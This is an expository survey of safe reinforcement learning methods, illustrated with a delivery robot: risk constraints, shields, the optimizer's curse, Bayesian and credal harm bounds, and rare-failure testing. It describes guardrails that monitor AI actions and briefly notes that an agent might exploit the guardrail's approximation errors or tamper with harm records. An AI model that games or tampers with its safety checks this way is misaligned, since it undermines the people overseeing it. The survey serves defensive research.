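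Their other objections are practical. A weight doesn't set an acceptable level of harm, so a designer has to find a suitable weight by trial and error. In their example, which concerns the size of a network rather than its safety, this took seven full training runs. Weights also transfer poorly between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looked for the largest fixed weight that kept the return above 75% of its unpenalised level, and found values from 1 to 30 across five tasks.

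Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a penalty weakens accountability, because lowering a weight looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a limit from 2% to 3% is plainly a decision to accept more harm. Their argument seems right for collisions. They accept penalties for soft preferences, which is probably how the robot should treat scuffed parcels. A designer can combine a limit on collisions with a penalty for scuffs.

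### When the filter forbids everything

Suppose that lorries reverse into the bay, so waiting carries a 3% chance of a bump with a loss of 10. A 1% limit on the probability of any harm then rules out all three actions, and the robot needs a fallback. The candidate with the lowest expected harm, which here is waiting at 0.3, is a better fallback than the one with the lowest failure probability, which is cutting across, because cutting across has by far the worst possible loss.

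The agent could instead hand control to a trusted policy or ask a person, as in some of the algorithms that García and Fernández survey. Either works only if there is still time and a safe way out. Moldovan and Abbeel, also covered in the survey, restrict the agent to policies that keep at least a set probability of returning to the starting state. The agent has to respect this limit before it is in danger, because a crashed helicopter cannot return.

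### Limits that allow too much in total

A filter that allows a 5% risk at each step allows a 72% risk over 25 steps. Scoring the risk of the whole run doesn't necessarily prevent this. If each score assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on, the agent can take a 5% risk now and another at the next step, and both actions will pass the filter.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a violation budget for the whole run, which the agent divides among the states it may reach next. Suppose a robot has a budget of 2%, and rolling off the kerb carries a 1% chance of an immediate collision and a 10% chance of meeting a forklift. The immediate risk uses half the budget. The remaining 1% allows a 10% risk after meeting the forklift, since 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, provided that the robot allots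 nothing to the case where the way is clear. If it meets the forklift, it may brake, which carries a 10% risk, but not try to cross first, which carries a 40% risk.

The budget for a state must be at least an upper bound on the risk of the safest policy from that state, so the agent always has at least one permitted choice. If the safest response to the forklift carries a 2% risk, rolling off the kerb needs a budget of at least 1.2%, and a robot with a budget of 1% has to stay where it is. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute these budgets from the worst transition probabilities that fit the data.

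Average harm can also hide dangerous states. In the earlier example where all the collisions happen on wet ground, a budget of 4 still lets the robot cut across every time, although each wet crossing carries a 10% risk. Zhang, Yang and colleagues argue that a single multiplier tends to make agents too cautious in safe states and too lax in dangerous ones. They train a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state. This makes oscillation worse, because changing the multiplier for one state also changes it for similar states, so they add a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect before the multiplier has adjusted. In their experiments, the method beat earlier ones on both safety and return.

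### Excess caution

Any of these rules can also make an agent useless. In a simulated maze from *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, an agent could take a short path with a small chance of a very high cost or a long path with a fixed, acceptable cost. An agent that constrained average cost took the short path. One that constrained the CVaR of its costs should have taken the long path, but it sometimes took neither. According to the paper, the agent overestimated the long path's cost and so explored too cautiously.

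Its remedy is to explore with optimistic estimates of both reward and cost. The agent then tried the long path, learned its true cost and settled on it. Optimistic cost estimates deliberately understate danger for a while, so this method seems better suited to a simulator than to a real yard.

Softening a pessimistic rule does not always work. Chris Gaskett found an existing worst-case algorithm too pessimistic on a simulated cliff walk, and then tried setting the next state's value halfway between the values of its best and worst actions. García and Fernández report that this was just as pessimistic, although the agent sometimes reached its goal.

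### Why the lowest estimate is usually too low

An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated risk will tend to underestimate that action's risk, even if each estimate is correct on average. Suppose ten routes across the yard each have a true collision risk of 2%, and the robot has tried each one 100 times in simulation. There is a 76% chance that at least one route shows no collisions. If the robot picks the route with the fewest collisions, its estimate for that route will average about 0.25%, an eighth of the true risk. Rejecting routes with an estimated risk above 1% gives little protection, because each route has a 40% chance of passing by luck, and at least one of the ten will pass 99% of the time.

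*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this error for decisions in general. The lowest risk estimate cannot be higher than the estimate for the truly safest action, which is correct on average. The lowest estimate therefore averages no more than the lowest true risk, and the true risk of the action the agent picks is at least that high.

The error grows with the number of candidates. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's examples, in which all the options are equally good and the estimates have normally distributed errors. On average, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. Real differences between the options reduce the error, but less than the original paper stated. For three options one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction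 raises the figure from 0.22 to 0.54. Errors that all the estimates share matter less for the choice. If a simulator underestimates every risk by the same amount, the ranking stays the same.

Learning over many steps can compound the problem, because an agent that updates each estimate from the lowest estimate at the next step passes the error back to earlier steps. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the cost estimates of two standard algorithms with averages over 1,000 simulated runs. The estimates were consistently too low during training, so dangerous actions with high rewards looked safe. Their remedy stores unsafe states in a memory and adds a cost to any state that resembles them. It reduced violations considerably at a similar level of reward.

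*Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a planner headed for the crash state, because an action it had never tried had a low estimated cost and a crashed robot incurred no further costs. A fixed penalty for crashing stopped this, but the paper describes removing routes into the crash state from the planner's options as more robust.

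To correct this bias, Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards what the agent would have expected beforehand, with noisier estimates moved further. Suppose the agent gives its experience with similar routes the same weight as 100 crossings with two collisions. A route with no collisions in 100 crossings then gets an estimate of 2/200, or 1%, instead of zero. If the prior expectation is right, ranking the actions by these adjusted estimates removes the bias.

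Ben-Haim asks where the prior would come from, which is a fair question for a robot in an unfamiliar yard. A hierarchical model can estimate the prior partly from how much the options differ, an approach that *The optimizer's curse* (2026) cites from two earlier papers. A simpler safeguard is to run fresh trials of the chosen route, since luck in the first set doesn't carry over to the second.

### Cautious Adaptation and later methods

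Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, tested two scoring rules in a system called CARL. CARL trains several neural networks in varied simulated environments to predict the results of actions. In a new environment, it generates candidate sequences of actions, typically 400 or 500 at a time, and uses the networks to simulate many outcomes of each. It takes the first action of the best-scoring sequence, then plans again.

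One rule averages the worst half of the predicted rewards, which amounts to maximising CVaR over the worst 50%. The other is a penalty:

score(A) = R(A) − λ × g(A)

where R(A) is the average predicted reward of sequence A. For each step, CARL finds the share of networks that put the chance of a catastrophe above a cut-off of 50%, and g(A) is the sum of these shares. Zhang and colleagues derive the penalty from a constraint on the probability of catastrophe, but they fix λ at an arbitrarily high value instead of learning it.

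Although g(A) is called a probability, it does not measure small risks. If every network estimates a 2% chance of a collision from cutting across, none reaches the cut-off, so g is zero and the robot cuts across. The score rises above zero only when some networks estimate the chance of a catastrophe at more than 50%, which makes it more useful in unfamiliar situations than against rare accidents.

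The tests suited CARL because they put it in simulated environments unlike those it had trained in. These included a wider car, a longer pole to balance, a running robot with a disabled foot and a robotic hand with larger balls. With the widest car, only the penalty rule completed the turn, while the other methods hit the road's edge in nearly every attempt. On the running task, the penalty rule earned a reward of about 1,400, against nearly 1,200 for the same kind of planner without caution and 750 for the worst-half rule. The robotic hand dropped the balls more often under the worst-half rule than under the planner without caution, so avoiding low rewards was evidently a poor substitute for predicting harm.

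More caution did not reliably reduce accidents. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 25%, the car often did not turn at all, and it occasionally hit boundaries it had not encountered in training. With a cut-off of 75%, it had the most collisions at the larger widths.

Some later methods let the user state an acceptable risk instead of tuning such settings. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy known to be safe and a bolder, untested one. It caps how many times more likely the agent can be to take any action than the safe policy is. Raising the cap lets the agent move from the safe policy, which serves as the fallback, toward the bolder one.

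Prinster and colleagues estimate the risk at each cap by reweighting the safe policy's records of how often each action broke a constraint. They then choose the highest cap for which every policy they have checked stays within the limit, after a conservative adjustment for the small amount of data. Picking the least cautious policy that looks safe would bring back the selection error. They prove that their rule keeps the average risk within the user's limit. In experiments on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit even improved results, because the agent wasted fewer attempts on designs that could not work. The guarantee assumes that the environment does not change, and the method cannot approve an action that the safe policy never takes.

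## Bounds on risk when the environment is uncertain

If a robot has crossed the yard 48 times without a collision, the risk of crossing is still uncertain. Even if the true risk were 5% per crossing, the robot would have the same clean record about one time in twelve. The rules for choosing an action use a risk score. An average over the plausible risks is a questionable score because it can be 2% whether the robot has made 50 crossings or 5,000. An upper bound on the risk also reflects the amount of evidence, starting high and falling as evidence accumulates.

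### Learning probabilities by counting

Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, build a bound on risk from counts. Their agent can see which states within a few steps are unsafe, but it doesn't know how likely each action is to lead to them. For every state and action, it keeps a Dirichlet distribution, which describes beliefs about a set of probabilities that add up to 1. The distribution has one count for each possible next state. The starting counts form the prior, the agent's beliefs before it has any experience. After each step, the agent adds 1 to the count of the state it reached, which is exactly the update Bayes' rule requires.

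The average belief about a next state is its share of the total count. The variance of that belief is

p̄(1 − p̄) / (N + 1)

where p̄ is the average belief and N is the total count. Suppose the robot treats a crossing as one step with two outcomes, clean and collision, and starts with a count of 1 for each. After 48 clean crossings the counts are 49 and 1. Its average belief is a 2% risk, with a standard deviation of almost 2%. Counts of 980 and 20 would give the same average with a standard deviation of 0.44%.

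### Risk over several steps

Mitta and colleagues estimate an action's risk over m steps using the recursion for failure probability, with the agent's average beliefs in place of the true probabilities. They assume that after the first move the agent will always take the action with the lowest estimated risk. The horizon m is no longer than the distance the agent can see, so the agent knows which of the states it could reach within m steps are unsafe.

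The agent also needs the variance of this risk, which is harder to compute because the risk multiplies uncertain probabilities together. In the earlier example, rolling off the kerb had a risk of c + f × b, where c is the chance of an immediate collision (1%), f the chance of meeting a forklift (10%) and b the chance of a collision while braking (10%). Mitta and colleagues use a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the risk as a straight line near the average beliefs:

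error in risk ≈ error in c + 0.10 × error in f + 0.10 × error in b

The variance of the risk then follows from the variances of the three beliefs and the covariance between c and f. These two covary because they are outcomes of the same action, so a higher value for one leaves less for the other. Beliefs about different states or actions are independent.

If the counts for rolling off the kerb total 100 and those for braking total 10, the risk has an average of 2% and a standard deviation of about 1.4%. Although the robot brakes on only one crossing in ten, uncertainty about braking accounts for 44% of the variance because the robot has so little experience of braking.

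### Cantelli's inequality

An average and a standard deviation are enough for an upper bound. Cantelli's inequality applies to a distribution of any shape. It states that the chance of a value at least t above the average is at most σ² / (σ² + t²), where σ is the standard deviation. Setting this chance to 1 − C, where C is the confidence the designer wants, and solving for t gives the bound

Φ = μ + σ√(C / (1 − C))

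where μ is the average. With an average of 0.02, a standard deviation of 0.02 and 95% confidence, the square root is √19, or about 4.36. The bound is 0.02 + 0.02 × 4.36 = 0.107. The robot can be at least 95% confident that the risk is no higher than 10.7%, which is more than five times its average estimate. A filter with a 5% limit would reject the crossing at this confidence, but would accept it if the designer asked for 69% or less.

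The bound is high because it has to hold for every possible shape of the belief. The worst case is a belief that gives a 95% chance to a risk of about 1.5% and a 5% chance to a risk of 10.7%. The belief from 48 clean crossings is much smoother, with an exact 95% bound of 5.9%. The exact shape is hard to compute over several steps, so a bound that needs only two numbers is convenient, though here it is nearly twice the exact bound.

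The 95% is also approximate. Cantelli's inequality uses the true average and variance of the agent's belief, but Mitta and colleagues can only estimate them. They prove that their estimates converge if the agent visits every reachable combination of state and action infinitely often, which a cautious agent is designed not to do. The confidence also depends on the prior, which a designer may have to base on expert judgement.

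### When a better prior caused more failures

Mitta and colleagues use the bound in an agent with two learners. One learns which actions earn the most reward, and the other blocks any action whose bound exceeds a risk limit. If it blocks every action, the agent takes the one with the lowest average risk. The required confidence falls towards zero as the agent revisits a state, so the second learner eventually uses only the average risk estimate.

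They tested this agent on a simulated slippery bridge, a grid of 400 cells in which 4% of moves go in a random direction. The agent could move in four directions or stay put. It could see two steps ahead and calculated risk over two steps. It started with one of three priors. The flat prior gave every outcome a count of 1. The rough prior gave the intended move a count of 12, which implies a 75% success rate. The accurate prior gave it a count of 96, which matches the true rate of 96%. The results below are averages over ten agents.

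| Agent | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| Flat prior | 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Rough prior | 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Accurate prior | 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Accurate prior | 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary learner with a penalty | none | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

At the same 1% limit, the agent with the accurate prior failed almost 29 times as often as the one with the rough prior. It correctly estimated a 1% chance of slipping into an adjacent unsafe cell, which was just within the limit, so it walked along the edge. The agent with the rough prior overestimated that chance at 6.25%, so it kept one cell further away. The accurate agent stayed within the limit each time, but it took a 1% risk many times per episode and failed in about 3% of episodes. Lowering the limit to 0.33% cut its failures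 to 1.1 over 500 episodes. This setting also produced more crossings than any other except the rough prior with a 33% limit, which had 424.3 crossings but 32.1 failures.

Wrong beliefs do not reliably make an agent safer. When Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves, the agents with the rough and accurate priors failed about equally often at the 1% limit (14.5 and 15.4 times). But the agent with the rough prior crossed the bridge only 17.6 times in 500 episodes, compared with 391.7 for the agent with the accurate prior.

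With the flat prior, tightening the risk limit from 33% to 1% raised the failure rate from 11% of episodes to 28%. Near unsafe cells, an agent with no information estimated every action to be over the limit, so it picked one at random. If nothing bad happened, that action then had the lowest estimated risk, and the agent chose it on every later visit. In one cell next to an unsafe one, an agent kept choosing to stay put until it slipped.

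In a second test, the agent had to collect food in a maze while a ghost chased it. It failed in 77 of 311 episodes with a horizon of two steps, and in 68 of 275 with three. This is weak evidence for the longer horizon, because each result comes from a single agent. Both failure rates are also just under 25% because Mitta and colleagues stopped each run when the success rate passed 75%. They also point out that a longer horizon raises every risk estimate, which may have had the same effect as a lower risk limit.

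### The highest estimate among plausible theories

Averaging risk across theories can hide a plausible theory under which an action is very dangerous. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that the forklift drivers are careful, in which case crossing has a 1% risk, and a 10% chance that they are careless, in which case the risk is 11%. The average risk is 2%, which is not the risk under either theory.

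Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, base their bounds on whichever plausible theory of the environment gives the highest estimate of harm. Nobody knows which theory is true, and a majority vote among them fails if the true one is in the minority. But as long as the true theory is among those compared, the highest estimate is at least as high as the true theory's estimate. The difficulty is excluding absurd theories without excluding the true one.

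For data that are independent draws from a fixed source, they multiply each theory's posterior probability (its probability given the data) by the probability of harm under that theory. They then select the theory with the highest product. Once the robot has enough data,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ P(harm | selected theory)

The bound holds because the selected theory's product of posterior probability and probability of harm is at least as large as the true theory's, and with enough data the true theory has the highest posterior probability. The selected theory's probability of harm must therefore be at least as high as the true theory's.

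For the robot, the products are 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009 for careful drivers and 0.10 × 0.11 = 0.011 for careless ones. It selects the careless theory and uses 11% as its bound. If it gave careful drivers a 95% chance, it would select that theory and use 1%, which would be far too low if the drivers were careless. The result guarantees only that such mistakes eventually stop. It doesn't specify how much data the robot needs, and Bengio and colleagues can say how fast the posterior converges only under further assumptions.

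### Data that depend on the agent's choices

A learning agent's data are not independent draws, because its observations depend on its actions, which depend on its earlier observations. The true theory may therefore never become the most probable one. Bengio and colleagues use the weaker fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior probability. This holds because the inverse of that posterior never rises on average from one step to the next, so it has at most a δ chance of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ. If a share price behaved this way but had a larger chance of such growth, an investor could profit on average by buying at the start and selling after the rise.

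This gives a bound that holds at every step:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ highest product / (δ × prior probability of the true theory)

The bound is rarely useful. With 1,024 equally likely theories and a δ of 5%, the agent has to multiply the highest product by 20,480, which usually gives a bound above 1, the maximum for any probability.

A stronger bound uses a set of plausible theories. The agent ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. If four theories have posteriors of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, a cut-off of 0.1 keeps only the first two, because the third has 8% out of a running total of 98%, a fraction of about 0.08. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability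 at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at every step, and the bound holds.

With the same 1,024 theories and δ of 5%, α has to be below about 0.00005. When α is that small, even a very improbable theory can block the agent's actions.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these bounds on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions to earn rewards. Each of the ten actions had ten features that were either present or absent. Certain features added to an action's average reward, but the agent didn't know which ones. It initially treated all 1,024 possible combinations as equally likely, then updated their probabilities after each reward. The bandit exploded and ended the episode if a single reward exceeded a threshold, set at roughly the average reward of the best action. Seeking high rewards therefore risked causing an explosion, as when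 profit conflicts with safety.

A guardrail checked each action by comparing its estimated probability of causing an explosion with a threshold. Episodes lasted up to 25 steps but ended early if the guardrail rejected all ten actions. In 10,000 episodes for each setting, Bengio and colleagues compared their two bounds with the average risk over all theories and with a "cheating" guardrail that knew the true theory.

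Even the cheating guardrail needed a low rejection threshold to prevent nearly all deaths. At a threshold of 10%, the agent often died because a limit on the risk of each step still allows a large total risk over 25 steps, not because the guardrail's estimates were wrong. The guardrail based on average risk prevented all deaths at low thresholds but allowed many at higher ones, and the agent generally earned less reward with it than with the cheating guardrail.

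The plausible-set bound's results depended heavily on the cut-off α. When α was close to 1, the set contained little more than the most probable theory, so the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent died often. The agent earned more reward until the threshold reached 10%, when early deaths began to reduce its reward as well. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward even at high thresholds. At intermediate values of α, the bound did about as well as the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The bound for independent data was about as cautious as the plausible-set bound with a low α, although the bandit's data violated its assumptions.

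A separate run of 10,000 episodes, with random actions and no explosions, measured how often the plausible-set bound was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, the bound held much more often than the theory guaranteed, but mostly on fairly safe actions. For actions with a true explosion risk of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate below 50%. The bound can therefore have a high overall success rate and still fail on the actions the guardrail most needs to stop.

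The experiment also suggests that the guarantee is hard to obtain without making the agent much less useful. In this task, the guarantee is informative only when α is below 1/1,024, and very low values of α made the agent nearly useless. At more practical values, the bound had no clear advantage over the average.

### Assumptions and later work

All of these results require the agent to give the true theory a prior probability above zero. If it doesn't, the posterior can still concentrate on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth when the data are independent. But a theory can predict ordinary observations well and still be wrong about rare harm, so the safety bound no longer follows.

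The agent must also compute the posterior and find the most cautious plausible theory while it is deciding what to do. This was possible for the bandit because Bayesian calculations can be exact in toy settings, as Bengio explains in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. A realistic agent would need an approximation, perhaps from a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent might learn to exploit the approximation's errors. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a co-author described the paper as "basically maths plus some toy experiments".

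Two other problems would remain even with a perfect calculation. First, some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could show the agent that such actions are safe. Second, the agent learns about harm from records, so its data cannot distinguish the theory "harm occurred" from the theory "someone recorded harm" until the records are wrong. With a low enough α, both theories are likely to stay in the plausible set until then. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the agent can at least avoid being the first to tamper.

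Bengio and several of his co-authors are affiliated with LawZero, a Montreal organisation developing a predictor called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a guardrail for it that withholds a prediction if issuing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more, compared with withholding it. The odds are the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm. If the limit is a doubling of the odds and withholding carries a 1% risk, the guardrail blocks predictions with a risk of about 2% or more.

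A relative limit is strict when withholding is very safe and lenient when withholding is dangerous. The same limit would allow a rise from 30% to 40%. The paper acknowledges that cases where withholding is risky need a separate analysis, and that an agent needs a cautious default action. LawZero expects Scientist AI to monitor other AI systems and block harmful actions, but it describes the paper's safety argument as covering one specific risk.

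### Sets of probabilities

An agent can also bound a risk without choosing a prior. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that are all plausible given the evidence. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, include a probability in the set if it explains the data at least a fixed fraction as well as the best-fitting one does. In their driving task, that fraction was 15%. If a car has entered a cell k times without crashing, the best-fitting crash probability is zero, and the highest one in the set is

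1 − 0.15^(1/k)

This is 85% after one observation, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty.

The task is a simulated drive across a grid. The short route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives on it end in a crash. A detour takes 26 steps and never crashes. Because the penalty for a crash is only 8 and the reward for reaching the goal is 40, the short route has the higher average reward, 20.4 against 14. Löhr and colleagues gave each agent between 1 and 50 observations of every hazard cell and 1,000 of every other cell, then let it plan a route. They repeated this with 150 sets of data and simulated each planned route 1,000 times.

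An agent that maximised average reward under the best-fitting probabilities nearly always took the short route through the hazard cells, however much data it had, because that route has the higher true average reward. An agent that used the same estimates but maximised CVaR over the worst 10% of drives took the detour once its estimates reflected the danger. Until its data contained a crash, it estimated the risk as zero and drove into the hazard. This mistake is easy to make, because a cell with a 10% crash probability shows no crash in eight observations 43% of the time. The agent that maximised CVaR under the worst probabilities in its credal sets never crashed, whether it had 1 observation of each hazard cell or 50.

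The two cautious agents differ only in the credal set, so comparing them isolates its value well. But the task also gave the agents a well-explored detour. Even with 1,000 crash-free observations of each cell on the detour, the worst-case risks of its 25 intermediate cells add up to 4.6%. If the car had seen every cell on the map only 20 times without a crash, the same formula would give a worst-case crash probability of 91% for the detour and 48% for the short route. Worst-case reasoning would then penalise a route for its length, even if the route were perfectly safe.

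### Shields that adapt as the agent learns

Löhr and colleagues gave their agents a fixed set of data, but an agent that learns as it goes has to collect its own, and its current estimate of risk affects what it collects next. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) study this problem with a shield, a filter that blocks actions too likely to lead to an unsafe state. Their agent knows which states can follow each action but not how likely they are. Every 1,000 episodes, it re-estimates the probabilities from its experience and computes a new shield. The shield allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest.

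They compared three ways to estimate the probabilities:

- A point estimate is a single number, smoothed so that a few observations don't push it to an extreme.
- Guaranteed intervals, based on Hoeffding's inequality, contain all the true probabilities with a stated confidence, but they need a lot of data. For one probability at 95% confidence, 48 clean crossings would leave an upper limit of about 20%.
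- Linearly updating intervals start from a prior range and adjust it with each batch of data. They lack the guarantee but need less data.

A shield can assume the worst probabilities in an interval (robust) or the best (optimistic). If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that a robust shield, which is built on the worst case, allows only policies that are safe for every set of probabilities in the intervals. In their experiments, shields built on point estimates could exceed their risk limit. But cautious intervals were not always safer when the agent had to collect its own data.

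The exception was a simulated aircraft that had to avoid another plane. With the default setting, robust linearly updating intervals, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes on average over 100 runs. One of the less cautious options, a group of the point estimate and the two optimistic shields, reduced this to 5.2%. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent finds an imperfect route early and uses it often, so its intervals there become narrow. Less familiar routes keep wide intervals and look worse, so the robust shield keeps the agent on the familiar route. For most of the training, no action met the 95% requirement, so the shield had to choose among actions that failed it.

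Caution did help in other tasks. In one where an ant had to walk around a predator, a robust shield had the lowest failure rate, 2.8%. In another, where the agent collected rewards close to a gravity well, a robust shield reduced failures to zero, but the average reward was −2.56, compared with 8.27 for the default shield, which failed in about 4% of episodes.

The horizon often mattered more than the estimator. In a task with a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, the default shield let the agent take the dangerous road at every horizon up to 75 steps, and the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. With a horizon of 100 steps, which is the length of the road, the rate was zero. Near the gravity well, extending the horizon from 6 steps to 200 reduced the failure rate from 47.1% to 1.5% but also reduced the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

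A robust shield cannot distinguish an action that the data show to be dangerous from one the agent has hardly tried. If it blocks both, the agent never collects the data that would show the second is safe, which is how the agent with the flat prior got stuck on the slippery bridge. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and pick any action at random. Without these random steps, the agent tended to stop exploring once the shield had allowed one route, and it missed better routes around the predator and the gravity well. The random steps can cause harm, so using this method on a real robot would mean accepting some risk from unshielded actions in return for better estimates.

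## Simulated trials and the measurement of rare failures

A robot's designers can run the same action thousands of times in a simulator and count the failures without hurting anyone. But measuring rare failures this way takes a very large number of runs, and telling two rare risks apart takes even more.

### One crash in 50

Suppose the delivery robot cuts across a simulated yard 50 times and collides once. The obvious estimate of the risk is 2%, but one collision in 50 would be unremarkable at 1% or at 5% too. The exact 95% interval leaves out only the probabilities that would make this result very surprising. Its upper end is the risk p at which 50 crossings would produce one collision or none only 2.5% of the time:

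(1 − p)⁵⁰ + 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹ = 0.025

For one crash in 50 trials, the upper end of the 95% interval for the crash risk is about 10.6%. The lower end is 0.05%, the risk at which one or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is about 200 times the lower. A designer who cares only about the upper end can put the whole 5% chance of error there, which lowers the bound to 9.1%. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) defines this one-sided bound as a binomial tail inversion.

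The interval from fifty crossings is too wide to settle what the robot should do. With a reward of 12 and a collision loss of 200, cutting across is worth 11.9 on average at the lower end and −9.3 at the upper end. Going round is worth 6.5, so the robot should cut across only if the collision risk is below 2.75%. If it kept colliding at the same rate, it would need nearly 2,000 crossings to show that cutting across is better. Forty collisions in 2,000 crossings give an interval from 1.4% to 2.7%, with the upper end just below the 2.75% threshold.

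### No crashes at all

A clean record also gives an upper bound. If the risk is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the risk at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. Fifty clean crossings rule out a risk above roughly 6% (5.8% exactly), and ruling out a risk above 0.1% takes 3,000. The Bayesian bound with a flat prior is nearly the same. For 48 clean crossings it is 5.9%, compared with 6.1% from the exact formula.

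In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to show that the accident risk is below one in 100 million per mile. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 million miles without an accident.

The bound assumes that the runs are independent, that the policy doesn't change, and that batches aren't selected for their good results. Selecting the batch that had the fewest failures by chance understates the risk, just as selecting the route that looked safest by chance does.

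### Why ranking actions takes more runs

To choose between two actions, the robot needs to know which one is riskier. Suppose one has a true risk of 0.1% and the other 0.2%. The standard formula for the number of runs each action needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. With these values, n is 7.85 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or about 23,500 runs per action. The two actions would fail about 24 and 47 times.

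Certifying a single policy takes fewer runs than comparing the two actions, which takes 47,000 in total. If the policy's true risk is 0.1%, about 9,700 runs give an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the risk is below 0.2%. A designer also certifies a policy as a whole, but the ranking of actions can change from state to state, so the comparison may have to be repeated in each one. Comparing three candidate actions in each of 100 states would take about 7 million runs.

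Designers can reduce the number of runs needed by testing both actions against the same simulated forklifts, so that differences in traffic cancel out. At best, when the safer action fails only in runs where the riskier one also fails, this cuts the number to about a third.

Uesato and colleagues tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. After 500,000 runs, more than it had taken to train the humanoid, 36 versions had never fallen, so counting falls gave no way to rank those 36.

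### Importance sampling

For small risks, the precision of an estimate made by counting failures depends almost entirely on how many failures are observed. *Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026) measures precision by relative error, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true probability p. For n ordinary runs, the relative error is √((1 − p)/(np)), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures, however many runs that requires.

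Importance sampling gets more failures out of the same number of runs. The designers replace the normal frequencies of conditions in the simulator, P(x), with frequencies Q(x) that make dangerous conditions more common. They then weight each run by how much more or less often its conditions would normally occur:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] × failureᵢ

where N is the number of runs and failureᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. The weights exactly undo the change in frequencies on average, so the estimate is unbiased, provided that Q gives some chance to every condition in which the robot can fail.

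Suppose the yard is icy on one crossing in 1,000, and the robot collides half the time on ice and never otherwise. The true risk is 0.05%, and 1,000 ordinary runs have a 61% chance of producing no collisions. If the designers put ice in half of the runs instead, each icy run has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. About 250 of the 1,000 runs end in a collision. Their weights add up to 0.5, and dividing by 1,000 gives the true risk of 0.05%. The standard error is about 5% of the estimate. Plain counting would need about 670,000 runs to be as precise.

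Suppose that low sun also blinds the robot's camera on one crossing in 1,000, again causing a collision half the time. The true risk is then 0.1%. If the altered simulator never produces low sun because nobody thought of it, the estimate settles at 0.05%, and its small standard error does not reveal the omission.

Producing low sun very rarely is hardly better. If low sun appears in one run in 100,000, each such run has a weight of 100. The estimate is now unbiased, but about 199 out of 200 studies of 1,000 runs each would still give roughly 0.05%. The remaining one would include a collision in low sun and give about 10%.

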